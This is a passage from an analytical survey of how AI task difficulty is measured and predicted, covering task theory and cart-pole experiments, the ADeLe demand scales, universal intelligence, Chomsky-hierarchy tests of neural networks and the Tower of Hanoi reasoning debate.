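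Intricacy doesn't fully measure how demanding a task is. The driving task has the same causes whether the deadline is five seconds or two and a half, but the shorter deadline is physically impossible to meet. Belenchia could reply that time limits count toward difficulty rather than intricacy. But the thesis offers three other ways to measure intricacy, including the 2016 ratio of solutions to action sequences, and these don't agree with one another. Intricacy is also supposed to be independent of the starting conditions. If the car starts at position 6 instead of 2, the graph of causes stays the same, but the share of constant settings that succeed rises from 15% to 50%.

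Eberding, Belenchia and colleagues (2021), in *About the Intricacy of Tasks*, present intricacy as a multidimensional measure that depends only on physical properties of the task and its environment. They too would calculate difficulty by relating intricacy to what a learner knows. They refer to a companion paper, *Elements of Task Theory*, by Belenchia, Thórisson and two colleagues, for a fuller account of causal knowledge and levels of detail.

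Belenchia suggests several experiments. One would make a task steadily more intricate until each learner failed. Another would use two tasks that share some causes, to see how much learners carry over from one to the other. The thesis doesn't report results for either, so it is still unknown whether intricacy predicts how well any system will do.

### Reversing the controls

This group's best experiment is in *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021). It used SAGE, which succeeded FraMoTEC and works with a wider range of AI systems. Five learning programs practised the cart-pole task. Four were reinforcement learners, and the fifth was ONA, a reasoning system whose designers aim at general intelligence. An attempt ended when the pole tipped more than 12 degrees or the cart moved more than 2.4 metres from the centre. A program had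 mastered the task when 100 consecutive attempts lasted an average of 3.9 seconds.

The researchers then reversed the controls, so that the command for left pushed the cart right. Once a program had learned the new version, they restored the original.

The reversed task mirrors the original, with the same six equations and the same arrows, and would be exactly as hard for a beginner. But all five programs did much worse when the controls changed, and several needed more practice to recover than they had needed to learn the original task. After the original controls were restored, only ONA did about as well as it had before the change. In runs where one reinforcement learner practised with reversed controls for between 250 and 1,000 attempts, longer practice led to worse performance once the original controls returned.

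These results support separating intricacy from difficulty, since the physics stayed the same while the difficulty for a trained program changed enormously. They also show that the physical description predicts little without knowledge of the learner. Two of the five programs mastered the task faster after every switch, which Eberding and colleagues attribute to those programs' constant exploration. An evaluator could not have identified those two programs from a graph of the cart and pole.

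In another condition, the programs received a signal that showed whether the controls were reversed. The signal helped three of them, including ONA, but the other two never mastered the task. The researchers suspect that unsuitable settings caused the failures, because they had kept each program's settings the same throughout.

The comparison between programs is weaker than it looks, because the programs weren't doing quite the same task if the body is part of the task, as Thórisson and colleagues maintain. Two of the programs couldn't handle continuous measurements, so the researchers divided the measurements into ranges. One of these programs could distinguish 12 ranges for the pole's angle, and ONA only four. ONA also had a third command, which applied no force. Eberding and colleagues acknowledge that dividing up the measurements gives a program some of its designers' knowledge.

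### Contracts, keystrokes and language models

All these examples involve moving objects, while the assistants that companies now buy mostly work with text. Suppose an assistant has to draft a contract between the airline and a hotel. One draft limits the hotel's liability to €10,000 and another limits it to €100,000. The drafts differ by a single zero and take practically the same time and energy to write, but the airline could lose a great deal of money if it signs the wrong one. Physical measures of the drafting seem to miss everything that makes the task hard.

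Thórisson and colleagues anticipate this when they say that all worthwhile activities of AI systems "will eventually result in physical events". A contract does lead to payments, affects whether guests get rooms, and may lead to a court hearing. A physical description of the task therefore exists, but to use it, an evaluator would need dynamics that predict what lawyers, judges and hotel managers will do over several years. Thórisson and colleagues concede that even washing the dishes involves a large set of variables and dynamics.

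A better defence is that most of the definitions don't depend on physics. An evaluator can write down the variables, rules, initial state and goal states of an airline's database. Some of the measures don't depend on physics either. An assistant that drafts a contract may wait months to find out whether a clause works, while one that books a flight gets a confirmation in seconds, and anyone can measure that difference in feedback latency. The definitions can therefore cover office work, but the common units that made the aircraft comparison attractive cover only part of it. Both jobs' latencies can be measured in units of time, but there is no common unit for how ambiguous a clause is.

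Choosing the level of detail is another problem. Belenchia makes it part of the task, so drafting a contract letter by letter and drafting it clause by clause count as different tasks, and the more detailed one is more intricate. A system's sensors and motors limit how much detail is useful. That limit is informative for a cart, but less so for a language model, which reads and writes text, because nobody has a causal graph leading from individual words to a judge's decision.

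None of the experiments with FraMoTEC or SAGE described above used a language model. Belenchia proposed testing ONA's parent system, another reasoning system and a reinforcement learner. A later master's thesis from the group, Talevi's *Meaning Generation in Autonomous Grounded Systems* (2023), builds on the theory's definitions and causal graphs to explain how a machine could work out what a piece of information means for its goals. Talevi grants that language models lead on many standard language tests but criticizes them for hallucinating and for lacking robust knowledge that they can revise.

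Applying the theory to a language model would start with deciding which part of the system is the body. The obvious candidate is the harness, through which the model acts. A harness with a single command for booking a flight does much of the booking task for the model, while one that only lets the model move a mouse pointer turns the same request into a long series of small steps. Since a different body makes a different task, the theory gives a clear reason to report the harness with every score.

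But many harnesses also manage the model's memory, which Thórisson and colleagues count as part of the agent itself. The adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 improved the model's memory but gave it no new moves in the games. The adapter is therefore part of the controller by the 2016 definitions, although it sits in the same software as parts of the body. An evaluator would have to separate the controller from the body before comparing the scores.

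Difficulty would be even harder to calculate, because it depends on what the learner already understands. Researchers can train a cart-pole program from scratch and record every attempt. With a language model, they would have to find out which of a task's causes the model had already learned from its training text, which they usually can't inspect.

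## Can tasks be classed by the abilities they demand?

Evaluators can infer a language model's abilities from its test results, even if they can't inspect what it has learned. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each test item by how much it demands of 18 abilities, run a model on the items, and find the demand level at which it starts to fail. Tasks with the same ratings form a class, whatever their subject. Evaluators could place an unanticipated task in a class from its description, before any system had tried it.

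### Eighteen ratings for each item

Each scale has a rubric, a page of instructions that describes levels 0 to 5 and gives three example items for each level. Level 0 means the item doesn't require the ability, and the top level is open-ended.

| Group | What the scales cover |
|---|---|
| 11 abilities | Attention; understanding and producing language; forming new concepts; three kinds of metacognition, such as knowing what one doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning |
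| 5 kinds of knowledge | Everyday life and the natural, social, formal and applied sciences |
| 2 other demands | How unusual the item is, and how long a competent person would need for it |

A 19th number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

A puzzle about what follows from statements like "all A are B" might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for modelling other minds. Handling a dispute over a minibar charge would take some of both abilities, as well as knowledge of consumer law, which belongs to the applied sciences.

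Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They call the result ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". They tested 15 language models on it, from the tiny Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, they plot its success rate at each demand level, using only items on which no other demand is higher. They fit an S-shaped curve to the points, and the ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of the natural sciences, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3. It correctly answered 62% of the nearly 3,800 items used for that curve. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5 would lower its average to below 40%, but wouldn't change its success rate at any level or its ability. Unlike the scores of systems A and B, the ability doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard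 items. It also doesn't depend on which other models evaluators have tested, unlike an estimate on Epoch AI's scale.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the use of such a profile with a system whose four abilities are at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item that demands levels (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the system will fail, because the item demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. The same comparison explains the failure and shows that, for the system to succeed, either its second ability must improve or the item must demand less of that ability.

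The prediction assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that turns each gap between ability and demand into a chance of success and averages the chances. For the four gaps in the illustration, the chances are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67% and their geometric mean is 52%, so neither clearly predicts the failure. Abilities that the item doesn't require raise the average.

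*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) leaves those abilities out. Its adjustable rule ranges from averaging the remaining gaps, which gives 62% here, to counting only the worst one, which gives 12%. Some tasks may suit averaging, and others may suit counting only the worst gap. A traveller who writes poor Portuguese can still win a dispute with a good legal argument, but even perfect Portuguese won't help if they have misread the bill.

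### What "reasoning" tests demand

Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to check a benchmark's construct validity. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items don't cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is supposed to measure, and it lacks specificity if its items also make substantial demands on other abilities.

Most of the 20 benchmarks had at least one of these faults. A Chinese civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on nearly every other ability. The items in three tests of reasoning about time varied little in difficulty. In a later summary, the ADeLe Team compared what the makers of 14 benchmarks said their tests measured with what the ratings showed. For nine of them, including the question sets from the American SAT and LSAT exams, the two did not overlap. A benchmark can fail this strict criterion simply because its items are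 all about equally demanding, so the result doesn't mean that the LSAT requires no logic.

The scales are more useful for settling arguments about whether language models can reason. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe a 14-billion-parameter model that gets nearly everything right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, it solves 61.8% of the easy half and 13.3% of the hard half. The ratings suggest that its scores differ because the problems demand different levels of logical and quantitative reasoning. The easy olympiad problems mostly require level 3, while more of the hard ones require level 4, and the model's ability is close to these levels. Without the ratings, a researcher could cite the GSM8K score as proof that the model reasons, or the score on the hard olympiad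 problems as proof that it doesn't.

Benchmark makers can also make items harder without demanding more reasoning. If an item asks for ten simple additions and gives credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets 95% of single additions right would pass about 60% of such items (0.95¹⁰). Under the rubrics, such an item counts as a longer task at the same level of quantitative reasoning.

### Predicting single answers

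To predict whether a model will pass a particular item, Zhou and colleagues train a separate random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, for each of the 15 models. Its only information about an item is the 19 numbers that describe the item's demands. They compare it with two predictors that use the text of the question. One is a random forest that uses a numerical summary of the words, and the other is a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict success. Fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the forest that uses demands.

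They score the predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If we pick at random one item the model passed and one it failed, the AUROC is the probability that the passed item got the higher prediction. Suppose the predicted chances of passing were 90%, 70% and 40% for three items the model passed, and 60% and 20% for two it failed. There are six ways to pair a pass with a failure, and the pass has the higher prediction in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing at random gives 0.5, and ranking every pass above every failure gives 1.

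The researchers tested the predictor first on new items from tasks it had trained on, then on whole tasks withheld from its training, and finally on whole benchmarks withheld from its training. These are the preprint's averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
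| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The *Nature* supplement gives 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for the demand ratings, within 0.001 of the preprint's figures. (Two of its captions appear to swap "task" and "benchmark".)

On familiar tasks, the ratings predict no better than the fine-tuned model. They have an advantage on new material, where predictors that rely on wording do worse and the summary of the words does slightly worse than guessing.

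The predicted chances were also close to the actual success rates on withheld benchmarks, off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. An airline could therefore use such predictions to estimate how many of a thousand unfamiliar requests its assistant will handle, even if it couldn't predict very well which ones.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for a general audience, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. That number matches GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which isn't an accuracy and was measured on new items from familiar tasks. The two measures can differ greatly. For example, o1 passed 84% of the items, so always predicting success for it would be 84% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5. On withheld benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for the Llama model.

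### Why new benchmarks are harder to predict

The ratings predict worst on withheld benchmarks, which are the closest thing in this study to unanticipated tasks. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen pass a quarter of the time.

The average also doesn't show that results differ between kinds of model. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on withheld benchmarks, and for the other five models that reason at length before answering, it was between 0.68 and 0.73 on the withheld benchmarks. The fine-tuned predictor did almost as well on o1, at 0.70. Today's leading models also reason this way, so these results are more relevant to them than the average.

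The drop looks worse when compared with the results of a simpler predictor. For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how difficult each item seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, and trained a predictor on that rating alone. Its AUROC was 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on both kinds of withheld material. The AUROC of the predictor that used 19 numbers was therefore higher by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on withheld benchmarks. Still, unlike a general difficulty rating, the 19 numbers can be used to explain a predicted failure.

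Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to gaps in their data. Their benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, so a new benchmark may contain combinations that were missing from a predictor's training data. Their benchmarks also have too few items hard enough to make the best models fail. The researchers hypothesize that with better coverage, predictions for any new task could become as good as those for familiar ones.

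This is plausible for combinations that are merely missing. But 18 scales with six levels allow about 100 trillion combinations (6¹⁸), so even a much larger set of items would leave most of them empty, and the predictor would have to estimate those from similar combinations. Better coverage also wouldn't help when a model passes one item and fails another with identical ratings, for a reason that no scale measures. Zhou and colleagues give the example of models that answer a question correctly in one phrasing and wrongly in another. Both phrasings would usually get the same ratings.

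The good results on familiar tasks may also arise because the 20 benchmarks have quite distinctive patterns of demands. A random forest might learn to identify which benchmark an item comes from and predict that benchmark's usual pass rate. This would work well on familiar benchmarks but fail on a new one, and better coverage of demands would not make the predictions reflect what makes items hard.

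Researchers could test the hypothesis by adding benchmarks to the training data a few at a time and checking whether AUROC on the withheld ones rises towards 0.84. If it levelled off well below that, the scales would need to change.

### A language model as the rater

The method depends on GPT-4o's ratings, and GPT-4o is one of the 15 models under test. To check the ratings, five people applied the rubrics to a sample of items and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good, GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86. Before the discussion, the five people's agreement with one another averaged 0.83.

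Some disagreements were large. One multiple-choice question asks what results from fertilization. The people decided it required no knowledge of the applied sciences, presumably because it is basic biology, but GPT-4o rated that demand at 4.

The predictions depend on having a competent rater, but it does not have to be GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's ratings mainly reflected what is hard for GPT-4o, they should predict its results unusually well, and it was the most predictable model on familiar tasks. But it was still the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, did the rating. The average results also hardly changed, at 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74 in the three tests. A much smaller rater, Llama 3.1 8B, lowered them to 0.80, 0.76 and 0.71.

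A rubric can seem clear to the people who wrote it and still not produce a usable scale. Prunty and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 abilities that matter at work and had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them to about 19,500 items. On two scales, one for attention and self-control and one for remembering to do things later, the two models' ratings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of at most 0.09. The researchers dropped those two scales. On the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

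None of these checks covers items that are too hard for the rater. Someone who can't solve a problem may underestimate what it requires, and a language model might too. This will matter more as evaluators add items that only the newest systems can solve.

### What does a level mean?

The list of abilities draws on theories of human intelligence and on research on animals and AI. The levels also depend on what share of people could answer an item. According to the *Nature* supplement, an item is at level 1 if a group of 10 people would have about a 95% chance of including someone who could answer it. Level 2 requires a group of 100, and each further level requires a group ten times larger. At level 4 the group is 10,000, so about three people in 10,000 could answer the item.

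That is hard to reconcile with one of the preprint's own examples. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this might be level 4 for modelling other minds, but most children can answer it by about age five.

The random forest isn't affected much by this, because it uses only the order of the levels on each scale. The ability profiles are more vulnerable, because the researchers calculate each ability by leaving out items on which some other demand has a higher level. This makes sense only if a 4 on one scale is comparable to a 4 on another, and Prunty and colleagues say explicitly that they don't assume this for their own scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes a repair, which is to take items with known human results,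 estimate what share of the world's population would succeed at each, and convert that share into a level.

At the top of the scales, the ability estimates also depend on an assumption. Since the strongest models still pass many items at level 5, the data don't show where their success rate would fall to 50%. The researchers add an invented data point, a success rate of zero at level 20, and give it half the total weight when they fit the curve. For a model that passed everything up to level 5, almost any steep curve that falls between levels 5 and 20 would fit equally well. So although the scales have no maximum score, they can't measure an ability far beyond the hardest items in the collection.

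Some abilities are also hard to tell apart because items tend to demand them together. Prunty and colleagues had to merge their 16 remaining scales into eight for this reason. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their 19 numbers gave an AUROC of 0.74 on withheld benchmarks, almost the same as all 19 did. However, they chose the six partly by using results from all the benchmarks, including the withheld ones, which may have inflated that figure slightly. Eighteen scales may still be useful for explanation, but current benchmarks provide little evidence that prediction needs so many.

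### From exam questions to jobs

The items in ADeLe are text questions with answers that a program or model can grade. Few require much spatial reasoning or modelling of other minds, and hardly any involve acting over many steps. The rubrics have no scale for recovering from a mistake or for noticing that an airline's website has changed. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that developers have released much more powerful models and agents since the first version, and has invited other researchers to help build new versions. Microsoft says GPT-5 shows gains in reasoning over standard models, but the 15 models in the prediction tests all date from early 2025 or before.

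Prunty and colleagues brought the approach closer to real work by profiling six AI systems and surveying 410 employees in six kinds of job, from warehouse work to programming. Each employee chose five important activities. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. The researchers then calculated how well each AI system's abilities matched those priorities.

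This avoids having to rate thousands of workplace tasks, but it measures the relative importance of each ability instead of the level demanded. Suppose employees give social skills 40 points for handling complaints. An airline can then tell that social skills matter a great deal, but not whether the job requires level 2 or level 4. The resulting scores can rank AI systems for a job without showing whether any of them can do it, so Prunty and colleagues recommend using them to choose what to pilot. No item in the text tests given to the six systems reached level 5 on any of the merged scales, so their profiles are weak evidence of how they would handle the most demanding parts of a job.

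### Estimating difficulty before anyone tries

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, try to predict which tasks will be hard for agents before running any rollouts. A rollout is a complete attempt by an agent, which can take hours. The predictions are meant to help designers build tests with a suitable range of difficulty.

They collected results for 497 agents, each a combination of a model and a harness, on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in areas including programming, web browsing, computer use and cybersecurity. They used an item response model to estimate each task's difficulty from these results. They then tried to predict whether a task was hard or easy compared with others in its benchmark, using only descriptions of the task, the environment and the available actions.

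Of the kinds of information the researchers used to predict difficulty, a language model's uncertainty was the most useful on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the task description and writes out some reasoning about the task. A smaller language model then goes through that text, and the researchers measure how unsure this model is about each next word. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and estimated difficulty.

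| Information used | Familiar benchmarks | Withheld benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Numerical summary of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Uncertainty about the next word | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The combined method uses about one twenty-fifth as much text as ten real attempts at each task would, but it isn't very informative on a new benchmark. If difficulties follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.225 means ordering about 58 out of 100 pairs of tasks correctly, compared with 50 by guessing. Krsteski and Meyer consider the method most practical for adding new tasks to a benchmark that agents have already attempted. They also use its errors to find faulty tasks. A task that turns out much harder than predicted may be impossible or have a broken grader, and one that turns out much easier may be familiar from training.

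Earlier work on coding agents combined predictions of task difficulty with the agents' estimated abilities, then used AUROC to measure how well the combination separated successes from failures. Krsteski and Meyer's most important result for other research is that this method can produce a good score without any knowledge of which tasks are hard. Suppose a strong agent succeeds at 80% of tasks and a weak one at 20%, and a predictor assumes that all tasks are equally difficult. If we pick a success and a failure at random, the success comes from the strong agent and the failure from the weak one 64% of the time. Both come from the same agent 32% of the time, and those ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

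On the real data, assuming the same difficulty for every task gave an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark gave 0.806, although this can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. The item response model's difficulty estimates, fitted to these same results, gave 0.937.

The first of these problems doesn't affect the ADeLe results. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, so one that treated every task as equally difficult would get an AUROC of only 0.5. The second problem might affect the results, because a predictor that mostly learned that olympiad problems are harder than reading questions could get a respectable AUROC even if it couldn't predict which olympiad problems a model will solve. Calculating AUROC within each withheld benchmark would show how much of the 0.75 comes from differences between benchmarks.

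## Do mathematical classes of tasks predict where systems succeed?

The demand ratings in ADeLe depend on how a language model interprets a rubric. Computer scientists also classify tasks without a rater, by proving, for example, how much memory a solver needs or how quickly the computation grows with the size of the task. Such a class helps an evaluator with a new task only if systems perform similarly on the tasks in it.

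### Every computable environment at once

The most inclusive class contains every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use it to turn intelligence, which they describe as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a number. In each environment, the agent acts, makes observations and collects rewards that add up to at most 1. Its universal intelligence is

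Υ = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program in bits. As in Solomonoff induction, each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with K(μ) = 10 gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of one with K(μ) = 20.

This is a weighted average over tasks, like the one Dhar and colleagues proposed, but the formula specifies the task distribution, which they left open. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. By their measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so playing it well adds little to Deep Blue's score, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A simple program that records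 which action has brought the highest reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit easy patterns in many environments.

Nobody can compute the measure exactly. To show that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those may run forever. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test from the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and they say this problem makes the task far from simple.

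The length of a program also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a program for the game might be only a few bits long. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight in their measure, so even a 30-bit translation program can change that weight by a factor of about a billion.

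Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove how much this can distort scores. They consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score for a given language, in an environment where its first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. In another language that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999. Making every other description about ten bits longer is enough to give the environment that weight. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any strategy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, there is a language in which it scores almost as high as possible.

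A defender of the measure could say that nobody would choose such a language in good faith. Leike and Hutter agree that their languages are unnatural, but point out that nobody has managed to define a natural one. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard language doesn't help, because someone still has to choose the standard. The 2025 paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

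Even with an agreed language, the score would be of little use to an airline. Suppose the shortest description of its website and fares takes 100,000 bits. Making every booking perfectly would add at most 2^(−100,000) to an assistant's score. Booking skill would noticeably affect the score only if it also helped in much simpler environments.

### The cost of finding a solution

The length of an environment's description doesn't measure how hard it is to succeed there. Legg and Hutter themselves imagine a very complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

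Hernández-Orallo grades a task by its solutions instead. Suppose we search for a solution by trying every possible program, starting with the shortest. To reach a program of L bits, we have to go through about 2^L programs, and if each runs for S steps, the search takes about 2^L × S steps. The difficulty of the task is the base-2 logarithm of that number for the acceptable solution that is cheapest to find:

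difficulty = smallest value of L + log₂ S

For example, a task might have one solution that is 15 bits long and takes about a million steps (2²⁰), and another that is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps (2¹⁰). Their values are 35 (15 + 20) and 30 (20 + 10), so the difficulty is the lower value, 30. Program length alone would have favoured the first solution, although it takes about a thousand times as long to run.

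Difficulty also depends on how good a solution has to be. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, a test that researchers have used with dolphins and sea lions, the animal has to choose the panel with fewer dots. A computer program can do this without counting the dots, which vary in size, by picking random points on each panel and choosing the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. This succeeds 87% of the time with 100 points per panel, 85% with 50, and 75% with ten. Many studies count 80% as success, so checking 50 points is enough. If the standard were 99%, the program would probably have to recognize and count the dots, which would make the task harder.

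In this sense, an item has a difficulty only as part of a larger task. A program that always prints "2" solves both 6 ÷ 3 and 1,252 ÷ 626, so the second is harder only within a task such as dividing any two numbers. Hernández-Orallo suggests finding the program that needs the fewest resources to do the whole task at a low standard of success, then repeating the search as the standard rises. An item's difficulty is the amount of resources needed by the first of these programs that solves it, so easy items are those that even a crude general method gets right.

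Evaluators would struggle to apply this definition of difficulty to a booking assistant. A difficulty of 100 means about 10³⁰ steps of search, and program lengths depend on the programming language. The definition also describes a search from scratch, but a language model may have learned a method such as long division from its training text. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes the difficulty of acquiring a method from the difficulty of applying it, and a model that has already learned the method faces only the latter.

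### Four kinds of memory

The Chomsky hierarchy sorts tasks on strings of symbols by the memory a machine needs to handle strings of any length.

| Level | Memory needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed amount, however long the string | Tell whether the number of b's is even |
| Context-free | A stack, where the machine can read only the top symbol | Reverse a string |
| Context-sensitive | A tape limited by the length of the string, readable anywhere | Write a string twice |
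| Recursively enumerable | An unlimited tape | Simulate any other program |

A machine at one level can also do everything the machines at lower levels can.

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2022) tested whether these levels predict what neural networks can learn. The researchers trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks from the first three levels. The training strings had at most 40 symbols and the test strings had 41 to 500, so a network could pass only if it had learned a rule that also works on longer strings. For each type of network and each task, the researchers kept the best result and counted it as a success if at least 90% of the symbols were correct. The table shows four of the tasks. Guessing would score 20% on sorting and 50% on the other three.

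| Task | Level | Recurrent network | With a stack | With a tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | Regular | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Write a string twice | Context-sensitive | 50% | 53% | 100% | 53% |
| Sort symbols | Context-sensitive | 28% | 78% | 71% | 92% |

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed set of numbers. The plain version passed all four regular tasks and none of the other 11. With a stack, it also passed three of the four context-free tasks, and with a tape, it passed four of the seven context-sensitive ones as well. For these networks, the class of a task predicted success well on strings up to 12 times as long as the longest training strings.

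A task's class predicted very little about whether transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, would succeed at it. They passed only two of the 15 tasks, one regular and one context-sensitive. They could sort symbols but couldn't tell whether a count was even or odd, which takes a single bit of memory. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the way transformers represent a symbol's position caused the failures, because positions beyond 40 produced internal values that never occurred in training.

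Those results are now mainly of historical interest. Delétang and colleagues trained each transformer from scratch on one task, and in the main experiment it had to produce its whole answer without rereading any of it. Current language models can write intermediate steps and refer back to them, so their own text can serve as a kind of tape.

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 language models on 115 tasks from all four levels of the hierarchy. In a typical task, the model follows a machine's rules on a short string and reports how many steps the machine took, where it stopped and how many marks it made. The answer counts only if every part is right. The paper divides the context-free level into tasks for deterministic machines, which have one possible next step at any point, and tasks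 for nondeterministic machines, which may have several.

| Model | Regular | Context-free, deterministic | Context-free, nondeterministic | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33% | 21% | 29% | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 7% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42% | 21% | 19% | 14% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6% | 18% | 22% | 9% | 10% |

The models' results follow the hierarchy only loosely, although Dong and colleagues conclude that it strictly determines their order. Averaged over all 12 models, accuracy is 22% on regular tasks, 13% and 16% on the two context-free groups, and 10% to 11% on the top two levels. Only one model, Qwen3-235B, does worse at every step up the hierarchy. GPT-5 is three times as accurate on context-sensitive tasks as on deterministic context-free ones. The groups are small, and GPT-5's score of 7% is two tasks out of 29.

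Accuracy also fell sharply as the strings got longer, even at the simpler levels. An evaluator who knows only a task's level therefore doesn't know the string length, which may matter more. Ordinary programs did every task in under a millisecond, while the models took between ten seconds and six minutes on average.

### Towers, boats and token limits

Puzzles of adjustable size let evaluators make a task harder without changing its rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, used four of them. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents share a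 small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and restacking blocks.

The researchers took 25 samples at each puzzle size from models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to list every move. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning than they had on smaller puzzles, although they were well below their output limits. They did no better when the prompt included the algorithm for solving the puzzle.

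*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the test for much of the collapse. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the evaluators had marked the models wrong for failing to solve it. Listing the moves for the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens (pieces of text) per move, so the limit of 64,000 tokens allows at most 12 disks. In someone else's replication, a model had stopped early and written that it was doing so to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were right.

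Shojaee and colleagues then removed the unsolvable crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks, and their main finding held. The models still failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. On the eight-disk tower, the first wrong move typically came around the 40th of 255, long before the model could have run out of tokens. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed before the models reached the token limit, but suggests that they cut their answers short anyway. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not a wrong move near the beginning.

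The 15-disk programs are also weaker evidence than they look, because Lawsen ran few trials and standard solutions to the puzzle were probably in the training data. The programs show that the models knew the method, but not whether the models could have worked it out themselves or carried it out move by move.

### How a small error rate becomes a cliff

A model's performance can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. This can happen if the model has the same probability of getting each move right and one mistake ruins the solution.

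| Disks | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
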